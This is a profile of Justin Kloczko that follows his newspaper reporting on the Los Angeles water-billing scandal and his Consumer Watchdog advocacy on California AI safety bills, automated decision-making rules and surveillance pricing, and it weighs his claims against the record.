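# Justin Kloczko, tech and privacy advocate at Consumer Watchdog

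## From newspaper reporting to Consumer Watchdog

Justin Kloczko is a consumer advocate and former newspaper reporter who writes about technology, energy and insurance for Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit that campaigns on insurance, energy, healthcare, privacy and corporate accountability. His technology work covers data collection, artificial intelligence, algorithms companies use to judge customers, and surveillance pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same thing based on their personal data.

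Consumer advocates work on AI partly because companies use software in areas where consumer groups were already active, such as insurance, credit and car safety. Insurers use it to decide whom to cover, lenders use it to decide who gets credit, and robotaxi companies use it to drive. Kloczko has also worked on proposed California laws aimed at AI itself, including SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

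### Connecticut, Los Angeles and the water bills

Before joining Consumer Watchdog, Kloczko covered local government, education and the criminal justice system for three Connecticut papers, according to the organization's biography, *Justin Kloczko*: the Hartford Advocate, the Middletown Press and the Manchester Journal Inquirer. He later covered civil litigation for the Los Angeles Daily Journal, a newspaper for lawyers, where he reported the story he is best known for as a journalist.

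In 2013, the city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power switched to a billing system from the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and hundreds of thousands of customers received inflated or otherwise wrong bills. Several filed class actions. The U.S. Attorney's Office's 2023 announcement, *Former New York Lawyer Sentenced to Nearly 3 Years in Prison*, describes what the city's side did next.

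In December 2014 the City Attorney's Office hired Paul Paradis, a New York lawyer, as special counsel (an outside lawyer engaged for one matter) to sue PwC. Paradis already represented Antwon Jones, a customer with a claim against the utility. The office knew this, but Jones did not know that his lawyer also worked for the city. At a meeting in February 2015, at least one senior member of the office told Paradis to find a lawyer friendly to the city who would appear to represent Jones in a class action against the city. The city could then settle all the billing claims in one suit, on terms it liked. Those involved called this the "white knight" strategy. Paradis recruited an Ohio lawyer, did nearly all the work himself, and secretly arranged to take 20% of the other man's fees. The suit settled for $67 million, of which about $19 million went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Paradis's share was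 $2,175,000.

In a second scheme, Paradis promised David Wright, the utility's general manager, a job at $1 million a year and a luxury car. In return, Wright pressed the utility's board to give Paradis's company, Aventador, a $30 million no-bid contract to repair the billing system. The board relied on a report that Paradis had ghostwritten for a supposedly independent monitor.

Almost none of this was public when Kloczko began writing about it. His Daily Journal article *Counsel admits attorneys represented both defendant and plaintiff* (2019), dated 5 March, covered a hearing held the day before. Judge Elihu Berle asked how much of the $19 million had gone to Paradis, and the Ohio lawyer's attorney invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. PwC's lawyer, Daniel Thomasch, told the court that Jones had "essentially had a secret agent as his counsel."

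Kloczko then used sworn testimony obtained by the Daily Journal in *Feuer may have known about counsel's dual representation* (2019). James Clark, second in command to City Attorney Michael Feuer, had testified that he was sure he had told Feuer about a draft complaint naming the city's outside lawyers as counsel for Jones, though he had no specific memory of doing so. Less than two weeks later, the Daily Journal's *Judge asks about criminal investigation in LA billing matter* (2019) reported that Clark had submitted more than 50 changes to that testimony. When Feuer's spokesman said that Paradis and a second special counsel, Paul Kiesel, had never represented the city in the Jones case, Kloczko compared the statement with a 2015 transcript in which Kiesel urged the judge to approve the settlement "on behalf of the city."

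The longest of these pieces, the Daily Journal's *How LA's water bill suit became mired in controversy* (2019), drew on 500 pages of Kiesel's testimony. Kiesel said that senior city lawyers had approved the suit at a February 2015 meeting and that the people there called it the "white knight complaint." He could not produce a document to prove this. Kloczko also reported that Clark and Thomas Peters, the former head of the office's civil division, swore they had not attended, and that the spokesman said nobody in the office had known of any such plan.

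The federal account confirms much of this reporting, including the February 2015 meeting, the "white knight" label, the office's knowledge that Paradis represented Jones, and the kickback Berle had asked about. It does not name the senior official who gave the instruction. Some early details seem less reliable. The first story reported an admission that Kiesel had represented both sides. Two days later, *Kiesel out of LA water billing case* (Kloczko, 2019) reported that Kiesel's ethics lawyer flatly denied this and that Jones had testified he had not thought of Kiesel as his lawyer. The same article dated the approval of Aventador's contract to June 2016, eight months before the company existed. Prosecutors date the $30 million contract to June 2017, so the article was probably off by a year.

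### Awards, prosecutions and the question of credit

According to the biography, Kloczko "won LA Press Club awards" for these stories. The LA Press Club's *62nd SoCal Journalism Awards Winners* lists his coverage, titled "Los Angeles Department of Water & Power Scandal," in second place for local political and government reporting.

Three former city officials and Paradis, an outside lawyer, pleaded guilty in the federal case. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Head of LADWP Sentenced to Six Years in Federal Prison* covers Wright, and its *Former LADWP Executive Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison* covers David Alexander, the utility's former head of information security. Peters had threatened to fire an outside lawyer from a lucrative city job unless the lawyer paid off a former employee who was threatening to expose the collusive suit. Courthouse News' *Former LA city lawyer gets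 probation for aiding extortion* reported that Peters avoided prison because his cooperation with the state bar impressed the judge. Prosecutors had asked for 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former top city attorney gets 9 months of home detention* (2023).

| Defendant | Position | Pleaded guilty to | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wright | General manager, Department of Water and Power | Bribery | 6 years in prison, $75,000 fine |
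| David Alexander | Chief information security officer, same department | Lying to the FBI | 4 years in prison |
| Thomas Peters | Head of civil litigation, City Attorney's Office | Aiding and abetting extortion | 3 years' probation with 9 months' home detention, $50,000 fine |
| Paul Paradis | Outside special counsel to the city | Bribery | 33 months in prison |

Neither Feuer nor Kiesel is among the four.

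Consumer Watchdog's biography goes further and says that Kloczko's stories "led to the criminal prosecutions of multiple city officials." The prosecutions are on record, but it is much harder to establish whether the stories led to them.

The timing makes this possible. A U.S. Department of Justice charging document dates the grand jury investigation to March 2019, the month Kloczko's first stories on the scandal ran. Kiesel and Paradis withdrew as the city's lawyers the day after the first story, and Kloczko later wrote that they did so after the Daily Journal's report and inquiries.

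PwC's lawyers had already uncovered the arrangement through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted a brief that Thomasch filed on 1 March, before Kloczko's first story, alleging "a deceptive scheme of stunning scope." It also reported that Paradis withdrew days after Berle ordered him to testify under oath, which explains the withdrawal at least as well as a newspaper article does. By late March Paradis was secretly cooperating with the FBI, and prosecutors later said that his cooperation had helped to secure the other three guilty pleas. The announcements of Wright's and Paradis's sentences do not mention press coverage. Kloczko's articles may well have caught an investigator's attention, but the claim that they led to the prosecutions rests on his employer's word.

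Consumer Watchdog was also involved in the affair. Kloczko's 5 March story quoted Jamie Court, its president, demanding that Feuer fire four lawyers and refer the case to the state attorney general. Court wrote to Feuer the next day. The group reposted Kloczko's 11 March article, *Feuer Launches Ethics Investigation* (2019), on its own site, with the byline misspelt "Klozko." In July, when agents searched the City Attorney's Office and the utility's headquarters, the Daily Journal's *FBI raids LA city attorney's office over water billing settlement* (2019) quoted Court again, along with the attorney general's reply to a complaint from the group. Reporters routinely quote advocates, and Kloczko also quoted lawyers for every side, but Consumer Watchdog had itself campaigned on the scandal and has an interest in how much the coverage achieved.

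### Freelance work and The Debaser

Kloczko has also written for Vice, the Daily Beast, The New Republic, Los Angeles Magazine and the public radio station KCRW. His author's note at Knock LA, a local news site, also lists the Ringer among his outlets and describes The Debaser, his independent Substack newsletter, as "covering power and corruption in Los Angeles."

He continued to cover the Water and Power story through the newsletter. In Knock LA's *Former City Lawyer Says Garcetti's Office, DWP Steered Bogus Contracts*, published jointly with The Debaser, he reported on court filings in which Paradis said he had worked as an FBI informant and secretly recorded members of the utility's board and officials close to then-Mayor Eric Garcetti. The article opens with a text message that Paradis sent to an FBI agent in April 2019, alleging that the mayor's office knew of bid rigging. The headline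 attributes the claims to Paradis, who had a strong interest in showing how useful he had been to investigators.

According to his biography, The Debaser also led to his appearance in "The Housewife and the Hustler," a 2021 ABC News documentary on Hulu. The film is about Tom Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles plaintiffs' lawyer whose former clients accused him of fraud, and his wife, the reality television performer Erika Jayne. A Jezebel reviewer thought the filmmakers were too dazzled by the couple's glamour. The subject was familiar to Kloczko because Girardi's case, like that of the water bills, involved lawyers who betrayed the people they represented.

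### Consumer Watchdog and the advocate's job

The lawyer Harvey Rosenfield founded the organisation in 1985, and for years it was called the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights. Rosenfield also wrote Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that requires state approval of property and car insurance rates and lets the public challenge them. The group's income comes from donations, foundation grants and legal fees, including fees for challenges under Proposition 103. It was based in Santa Monica for many years and now issues its press releases from Los Angeles.

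Consumer Watchdog was working on technology before Kloczko joined. John M. Simpson, another former journalist, led its privacy work through much of the 2010s, campaigning over Google's handling of personal data and the testing of self-driving cars, both subjects that Kloczko later took over. After a fatal crash involving a Tesla in Autopilot mode, Consumer Watchdog urged federal regulators in a release to "go slow" on guidelines for self-driving cars.

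Kloczko was at Consumer Watchdog by about November 2022. One of his early posts there marks two years since California voters passed a privacy measure in November 2020. The post is described as the "latest" issue of Truth in Privacy, the group's technology newsletter, so the newsletter was already running. The oldest item in his Consumer Watchdog archive, an undated notice of a report on the data that internet-connected cars collect, may be earlier.

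Advocates write reports that journalists and legislators can cite, and letters stating their group's support for bills going through legislative committees. They also submit written comments to agencies that are drafting regulations; in California, the agency has to respond to these comments before the rules become final. Advocates make the same arguments to the public in opinion articles and broadcast interviews. They often use one piece of research for more than one purpose. When Consumer Watchdog published "Unseen Hand," a report on discrimination by automated decision-making, it sent the state privacy agency a letter the same week on how to regulate the practice.

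Between December 2025 and September 2026, Kloczko's page at Consumer Watchdog carried posts on a failed surveillance pricing bill, Uber's robotaxi plans, wildfire models in insurance, a climate case before the US Supreme Court and a state tool for making data brokers delete personal information. Some of this is close to newspaper work, such as a February 2026 item that used state records to show how few test miles Uber's robotaxi partner had driven. But advocates usually pair their findings with a demand, and readers should weigh the findings with that in mind.

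### The privacy law behind the work

In much of his writing about AI, Kloczko assumes some knowledge of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main data privacy law, which the legislature passed in 2018. It lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted, and forbid its sale. In 2020 voters strengthened it through a ballot measure, the California Privacy Rights Act, which added limits on the use of sensitive data and a right to correct errors.

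That measure also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes and enforces the detailed rules under the CCPA. Consumer Watchdog calls it the country's first dedicated data privacy agency. The rules matter because a statute may grant a right in one sentence and leave the agency to decide what a company must do to honour it. The first set took nearly a year and drew more than 1,000 pages of public comments, and Consumer Watchdog complained that the final version left out some key protections. The agency's work also covers AI because the 2020 measure told it to write rules on automated decision-making, which is software that makes or shapes decisions about people.

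Congress could undo all of this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal privacy law that set only minimum standards would let California keep its stronger protections, but one that set a ceiling would override them. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Congress took up in 2022 but never passed, would have displaced much of California's law. Businesses that favour a single national standard argue that complying with dozens of different state laws is costly and confusing. Kloczko opposed preemption and warned in an early post that the idea was "not dead."

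## Large-scale AI risk: SB 1047, Wall Street and OpenAI

### Voluntary promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises to the White House, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. The seven companies agreed to test the security of their models before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, among other things.

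Kloczko thought the promises were too vague to change much. In Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines*, posted on 27 July, he pointed out that many companies already tested their own models, and that the agreement didn't specify who would do the testing or what it had to cover. The companies had also agreed to publish the risks of their models, but without specifying how much detail they would give or who the information was for. He wanted President Biden to issue an executive order requiring companies to follow the government's existing AI Risk Management Framework and AI Bill of Rights.

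The promises had slightly more force than Kloczko acknowledged, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as consumer deception. An executive order was also weaker than the post suggested. Biden issued one that October, and by January 2024 Kloczko was warning that the White House had little power over private companies without Congress and that the next president could cancel the order. President Trump canceled it in January 2025. Unless Congress acted, binding rules would have to come from the states.

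### Banks and the next financial crisis

Kloczko gave that warning in *Hallucinating Risk*, Consumer Watchdog's January 2024 report on AI in banking. The title refers to AI systems' tendency to present false information as fact. In *Wall Street is betting big on AI. California consumers must be protected*, published on the news site CalMatters, Kloczko (2024) wrote that he had spent "several months combing through" patent office records.

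JPMorgan Chase had applied for a trademark on IndexGPT, software for choosing investments to suit a customer, and for a patent on a system to match investors with companies. Goldman Sachs sought patents on one tool to gather the data a trader needs to predict stock prices and another to recommend a hedging portfolio, a set of investments meant to offset losses elsewhere. Kloczko also cited figures from Evident, a firm that tracks companies' use of AI, showing that five banks had filed more than 90% of the industry's AI patents and that the top five had made half of its AI investment deals since 2017. He also cited a forecast that banks would spend $97 billion on AI by 2027.

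A patent application shows what a company wants to protect, but the company may never use the invention. Kloczko cites $12 billion to show JPMorgan's lead in AI research, but that was the bank's spending on all technology in 2022. The summary names Capital One as the leader in patents, while the body of the report names Bank of America, with 1,396 filed between 2010 and 2021. The two rankings may use different measures, but the report does not explain the difference.

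Kloczko's account of how AI could cause a crisis depends mainly on herding, which happens when many firms make the same decision because they rely on the same data or model. Gerard Hoberg, a finance professor at the University of Southern California, told Consumer Watchdog that trading systems probably all learn from the same past data, so they tend to react alike. When something happens that the data did not prepare them for, they may all make the same bad move at once. Hoberg also described a second route, in which an algorithm misprices a derivative, a contract whose value depends on another asset. Banks then take on too much of the risk, suffer a large loss and struggle to pay their bills, and a recession follows.

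The best precedent in the report is the 2008 crash, before which three credit rating agencies had used similar methods to judge mortgage debt, and all three were wrong. Gary Gensler had drawn the same comparison in a 2020 paper, and in October 2023, as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he called an AI-driven crisis within a decade "nearly unavoidable." Kloczko's example from 2012 fits less well. Faulty trading software made $7 billion in purchases and put its owner out of business in under an hour. This shows how quickly an automated error can ruin one firm, but the failure did not depend on other firms making the same error.

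The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, also warned in September 2024 that AI agents could send the financial system "swinging from crisis to crisis." But Kloczko's patent research is weak evidence of herding, because it shows that a few banks file most of the patents, not that they use the same models. He also found that every bank wanted its own version of ChatGPT. Separate systems would make herding less likely, unless the banks built them on the same underlying model or trained them on the same data, and patent records can't show whether they did.

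In the Consumer Watchdog press release, Kloczko said a recession could start with "a handful of powerful banks relying on a couple of biased algorithms." This mixes two problems, since a biased algorithm that turns down Black mortgage applicants seriously harms them but does not by itself make banks fail together.

Kloczko's remedies divide in a similar way. California's draft rules on automated decisions would help individual customers, as would warning labels on AI financial advice, which he wanted the United States to copy from the European Union. For the wider system, he adopted proposals from Public Citizen, another consumer group. Regulators would hold AI investment systems to the same standards as human advisers, and outside auditors would regularly check the models for herding. Only the audits address the crisis he warned about, and an auditor would have to compare several firms'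 models to detect herding.

### The case for SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to stop the most powerful AI models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. Consumer Watchdog sent a letter of support.

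Kloczko made his main argument for SB 1047 in mid-2024, in Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*. He argued that if companies like Facebook had been required 20 years earlier to show that their products were safe, the country might have avoided disrupted elections and widespread damage to mental health. The comparison is a reasonable argument for regulating early, but a weaker one for this bill, which covered mass casualties and very costly cyberattacks and would not have applied to the harms he blamed on Facebook.

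He then argued that the bill largely required what AI developers had already promised to do, "except they don't actually want to be held to it." Wiener made the same point, calling the bill "light-touch" and in line with companies' voluntary commitments (Fortune, 2024). This argument is hard to reconcile with Kloczko's post from a year earlier. If the 2023 promises were as empty as he wrote then, a law with real duties had to go well beyond them. The promises included testing, but a legal duty to be able to shut a model down was a much bigger demand.

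By his account, the bill would apply only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have to:

- establish a safe method of training
- submit risk assessments explaining how they would avoid catastrophic harm
- be able to shut their models down

The bill would also protect whistleblowers and create a state body to oversee AI development, and only the attorney general could enforce it. In April, Kloczko had called the assessments "self-assessments" in Consumer Watchdog's *As Washington Stalls, CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy*. Companies would still check their own work, which was one of his complaints about the White House promises, but unlike those promises, the bill would let the state take companies to court.

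### Testing the replies to critics

Opponents said the bill would push innovation to China, hurt start-ups and send developers to jail. Kloczko replied that the bill put no limit on computing power, that no developer would go to jail and that many companies would be unaffected.

He was right about computing power. The bill used a model's size and cost to decide which developers had duties, and a developer that met them could train a model of any size.

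Kloczko was too confident about the risk of jail. At that stage, companies had to submit their safety reports under penalty of perjury, which can carry a prison sentence in California. A developer who knowingly lied to the state could have faced prosecution, though critics exaggerated the danger, since an honest mistake is not perjury. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August. Kloczko's assurance was much safer when he repeated it that month in Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, which also reported the change.

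The $100 million threshold spared most small firms from direct duties. But many start-ups build their products on large models made by others, and *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that rules on those models would hurt the firms that depend on them. Under the August amendments, a company that spent less than $10 million adapting a covered model would not count as its developer, and responsibility would stay with the original maker. This protected the smaller company but gave the original maker a reason to be more careful about releasing models for others to modify. Kloczko did not address this indirect effect on smaller firms.

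In response to the fear that companies would leave, he argued that California had regulated technology for decades and that Google, Apple and Facebook had flourished there. This is in tension with his first argument. If Facebook grew up with no law requiring it to prove its products safe, its success is weak evidence of how companies would fare under one.

The amendments, several of them suggested by Anthropic, weakened the bill in other ways. They required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, replacing the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance." Kloczko also wrote that the attorney general could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophe. This appears to be a mistake, since injunctions are mainly meant to stop harm before it happens, and the change was meant to limit negligence lawsuits when no harm had occurred. After the bill passed, he wrote in Consumer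 Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?* that the last amendments had dropped the planned state agency, narrowed the testing requirements and reduced the penalties, but he thought the core of the bill had survived.

Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) disagreed, writing in *California SB 1047* that lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog." They run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wanted the bill to cover AI training data. Kloczko acknowledged some of this criticism, noting that the bill largely let businesses report on their own safety practices.

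### The veto

The business case against the bill was stronger than the warnings about jail. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the spring version required developers to determine that a model was safe before they started training it. This was a real difficulty, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, for much the same reason that businesses give for wanting a single national privacy law. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

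Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions. By this reasoning, a model's cost and size are poor guides to its danger, because a huge model might do harmless work while a smaller one helps run a hospital. Supporters could reply that the bill targeted dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, which they expected to appear first in the largest models.

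Kloczko responded the next day in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* but did not address that argument. He wrote that the SB 1047 veto "stings the most" and described the bill as "simply making companies test for safety," which leaves out the shutdown requirement and the threat of lawsuits. Most of the post is about influence. He listed the companies that lobbied against the bill and noted that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, opposed five of the technology bills Newsom vetoed. Earlier that month, he had reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was using a lobbying firm led by Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom attended during the pandemic. The lobbying firm said Kinney kept his work for Newsom separate from its clients.

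Readers have good reason to want this information, but it does not show that Newsom's objection was wrong. Kloczko also went too far in listing Anthropic among the companies that lobbied to kill the bill. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill, but it had told Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

MarTech's *Newsom vetoes pioneering AI safety legislation* included one of Kloczko's better-known quotes from that week, in which he was troubled by "the power that companies such as Google appear to have over the governor's office." The article is about SB 1047, but Kloczko was talking about Newsom's veto of a bill on privacy settings in web browsers.

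### SB 53 and the threats to leave

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor." Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
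|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing $100 million or more to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Test models, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut models down | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
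| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Status | Vetoed | Law |

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks and then to follow the plan they have published, but it sets no safety standard of its own. Before it passed, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Kloczko described SB 1047 as a law that holds companies to their own promises, which is a better description of SB 53. He appears to have published no view of SB 53.

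Companies kept threatening to leave California. Wong (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* that the industry had told the state's politicians to back away from strict AI rules or lose its business, and that activists thought the tactic had worked. OpenAI's leaders discussed moving if the state obstructed the company's restructuring, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by The Decoder, though a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. By August 2026 OpenAI had changed its position on regulation and was asking for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This somewhat supports Kloczko's view that companies can live with state safety laws, although SB 53 demands much less than the bill he was defending.

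### OpenAI's restructuring and the eye-scanning orbs

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. Its original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Both attorneys general had accepted the terms by 28 October 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and CalMatters (2025). The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion. Critics told CalMatters that the for-profit side could still end up in charge. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, objected that the charitable mission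 now comes before profit only in safety and security decisions. Kloczko appears to have made no public statement on the restructuring.

Kloczko has criticized Tools for Humanity, another company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It scans people's eyes with a white device called an orb and gives them a digital ID to prove they are human, along with some cryptocurrency. "You can't get new eyeballs," Kloczko told Wong (2025), in *Sam Altman's eye-scanning orbs have arrived, sparking curiosity and fear*, and predicted that the scans would leak. The company replied that the orb does not store its photos, and that users can keep an encrypted copy, which the company cannot read, on their own phones. If that is true, hackers would find no central store of eye images to steal. But Ashkan Soltani, a former head of California's privacy agency, told the newspaper that even without the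 images, the identifiers a company derives from them are permanent and remain linked to the person.

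## Personal data used to score and price people

### How a profile becomes a decision

Lenders, employers and colleges use software to predict from personal data, for example, whether someone will repay a loan or do well in a job. California law calls this profiling. Consumer Watchdog's *Unseen Hand* (2023), Kloczko's accompanying letter to the state privacy agency (CPPA), and his May 2023 CalMatters op-ed all cover its dangers.

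A company starts with information about an applicant, such as a résumé, a credit history or a record of visits to its website. Its software compares this with data on past customers or employees and produces a score or ranking. The company then uses the result to decide whether to approve a loan, whom to interview or how much financial aid to offer, sometimes without anyone reviewing it.

Bias can come from data about other people. If an employer builds a hiring tool from the résumés of its current staff, and most of them are white men, the tool may favor the words those men used. In the report's example, the tool might pass over the line "First female president of the Asian American Bar Association." A credit card company can also cut someone's credit limit because of how other customers at the same stores behaved. Tenant-screening software often confuses people with similar names, and more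 than 12 million Latinos in the United States share 26 surnames.

The report's main evidence on loans comes from a study of 2019 mortgage applications by The Markup, a news site. Consumer Watchdog wrote that lenders gave loans "40%-80% more times" to white people than to people of color with similar finances, and Kloczko repeated this in his letter. But The Markup's figures were for rejections, not approvals. For example, if a lender rejects 10% of white applicants and 18% of similar Black applicants, it is 80% more likely to reject the Black applicants, but it approves white applicants only about 10% more often. The gap is still serious, but the public mortgage data leaves out credit scores, so it can't show how much of the gap an algorithm caused.

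In the op-ed, Kloczko (2023) also cited the American Civil Liberties Union for the claim that 85% of algorithms this decade "will provide false analysis due to bias." The figure is a forecast rather than a count of faulty algorithms, and it appears to come from a 2018 prediction about AI projects by the consulting firm Gartner.

The report's evidence is weakest on colleges. Some vendors sell software that finds the smallest amount of aid likely to persuade a student to enroll, and Consumer Watchdog blamed such tools for students dropping out in debt. It gave figures for dropouts' debts but did not compare colleges that use the software with those that don't.

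### What Kloczko asked for and what California adopted

In the letter, Consumer Watchdog (2023) asked the CPPA to let people opt out of any "fully or partially automated" decision with legal or significant effects on them. Companies would also have to explain in plain language, before the decision, what data they use and how much each factor counts. Spam filters, GPS and other low-risk tools would be exempt.

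Kloczko took most of his examples from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A court in Amsterdam had ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to tell drivers how it calculated their fraud scores, even though it did not find that Ola made automatic decisions from them. France's regulator had found it illegal for universities to rank applicants and make offers automatically. But Kloczko asked for more than the GDPR's right to refuse automated decisions, which covers only those made solely by a machine. He also wanted to cover decisions made "partially" by a machine, which would have included the many cases where a loan officer or recruiter uses a score to decide.

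The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the law gave the agency no power to create an opt-out, and two technology trade groups said companies did not have to honor opt-out requests. Kloczko replied that voters had settled the matter in 2020. His reading was stronger, since the ballot measure required the agency to write rules "governing access and opt-out rights" for automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

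The agency's first ideas were broad. According to *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023), the November 2023 draft covered monitoring workers and tracking people in public places. The board was also due to discuss behavioral advertising and the use of personal data to train automated decision-making systems.

By 2025 the agency was cutting the rules back. Its staff estimated that the narrower version would reduce businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, or by about 83%. Those costs were central to the business case against broad definitions, which would make companies write notices and build opt-out systems for a lot of ordinary software. Governor Newsom also urged the agency to narrow its approach. The savings are large, but the estimate doesn't include the harm to a person who loses a job or a loan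 and never learns why.

Kloczko objected in an April 2025 op-ed, *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads*, describing a restaurant worker whose scheduling software withholds the best weekend shifts because of when she takes breaks or where she lives. Boing Boing's summary of the op-ed (2025) listed employment, criminal justice and access to essential goods among the areas the board had removed.

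The final rules, which the CPPA adopted in July 2025, cover significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education and health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements, which apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. That standard is much closer to the GDPR's "solely" than to Kloczko's "partially." An employer can't avoid the requirements by having someone rubber-stamp the result, because the reviewer must understand the output and have the power to change it. Kloczko's restaurant worker could ask how the software treated her, but she might not be able to opt out, since employers may refuse if a scheduling tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

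### AB 2930 and federal preemption

In 2024 the legislature considered AB 2930, a separate bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have prohibited discrimination by automated tools in decisions such as hiring and lending, and required companies to assess their tools for it. Kloczko criticized the bill, whose wording resembled a model bill circulated by Workday, a company that sells hiring software.

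The wording mattered because an early version covered only tools that made a decision or were a "controlling factor" in it. An employer could argue that a program ranking 500 applicants isn't a controlling factor, because a recruiter still chooses from the top 20. Kloczko's "partially automated" wording would have ruled out that argument. AB 2930 could still have been useful despite a company's influence on it, because it would have tackled discrimination directly, while the CPPA's rules mainly give people information and a way to opt out. Bauer-Kahan shelved the bill in August 2024 after amendments limited it to employment.

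Kloczko opposed federal preemption of state privacy laws because Congress could replace California's protections with weaker ones. The dispute over preemption has since spread to AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How surveillance pricing works

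Companies can use the same kind of profile to set prices. A retailer records a shopper's location, device, past purchases and movements around its website, and it may buy more from a data broker, a company that trades in personal data. Software then estimates how much the shopper would pay. The retailer can show a higher price to someone who seems eager to buy, or set a high list price and send coupons to people who would otherwise leave without buying. Dynamic pricing instead follows supply and demand, so everyone shopping at the same moment can see the same price.

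Suppose a thermometer costs a store $10. One parent, up at night with a sick baby, would pay $24, and another would pay $18. If the store must charge both the same price, its best price is $18, which sells two thermometers for a total profit of $16. If it knows what each parent would pay, it charges them $24 and $18 and makes $22, and the parent with the sick baby pays $6 more for the same thermometer.

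The result changes if the first parent would pay $30. A store with one price would then charge $30, sell one thermometer and make $20, and the second parent would go without. With personal pricing, the second parent could buy one for $18. So advocates and retailers can both be describing real effects. Competition also matters, because it is harder for a store to overcharge shoppers who can easily go elsewhere.

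### What the evidence supports

*Surveillance Price Gouging* (Kloczko, 2024) collects what he fairly called "known and suspected cases." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's March 2026 analysis, *AB 2564* (2026), covers several of the same cases and adds others. CalMatters' bill file, *AB 2564* (2026), includes a later investigation of Instacart, the grocery delivery company.

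| Company | What investigators found | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking sites | Rates fell by more than $200 a night, and once by more than $511, when a reporter switched from a Bay Area internet address to one in Phoenix or Kansas City | Location |
| Target | A car seat cost $72 more in the app inside a store than at the far side of the parking lot | Location |
| Princeton Review | Asian customers were nearly twice as likely to get a higher price for tutoring | ZIP code |
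| Orbitz | Mac users saw more expensive hotels | Type of computer |
| Instacart | Some shoppers paid up to 23% more for the same item from the same store at the same time | Price experiments |
| Uber and Lyft | Two riders got different fares for identical trips, by $1 on Uber and $5 on Lyft | Unknown |

The hotel and Target cases are good evidence that companies have used personal data to charge people different prices. But they involve broad facts such as location, which thousands of people share, and none of the cases in the table shows a company using a detailed profile to set one person's price. The Instacart investigation, by Consumer Reports and two other groups, involved more than 400 shoppers and found eggs at one Safeway offered at five prices, but a company can run a price experiment like this by assigning shoppers at random, without knowing anything about them. Instacart said it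 would end the practice.

Kloczko also got some details wrong. He wrote that Orbitz charged Mac users more, but according to the committee, Orbitz steered them toward pricier hotels, which is different from raising the price of the same room. He wrote that Staples charged more to people with fewer options, "such as being near a competitor," but a nearby competitor gives a shopper more options.

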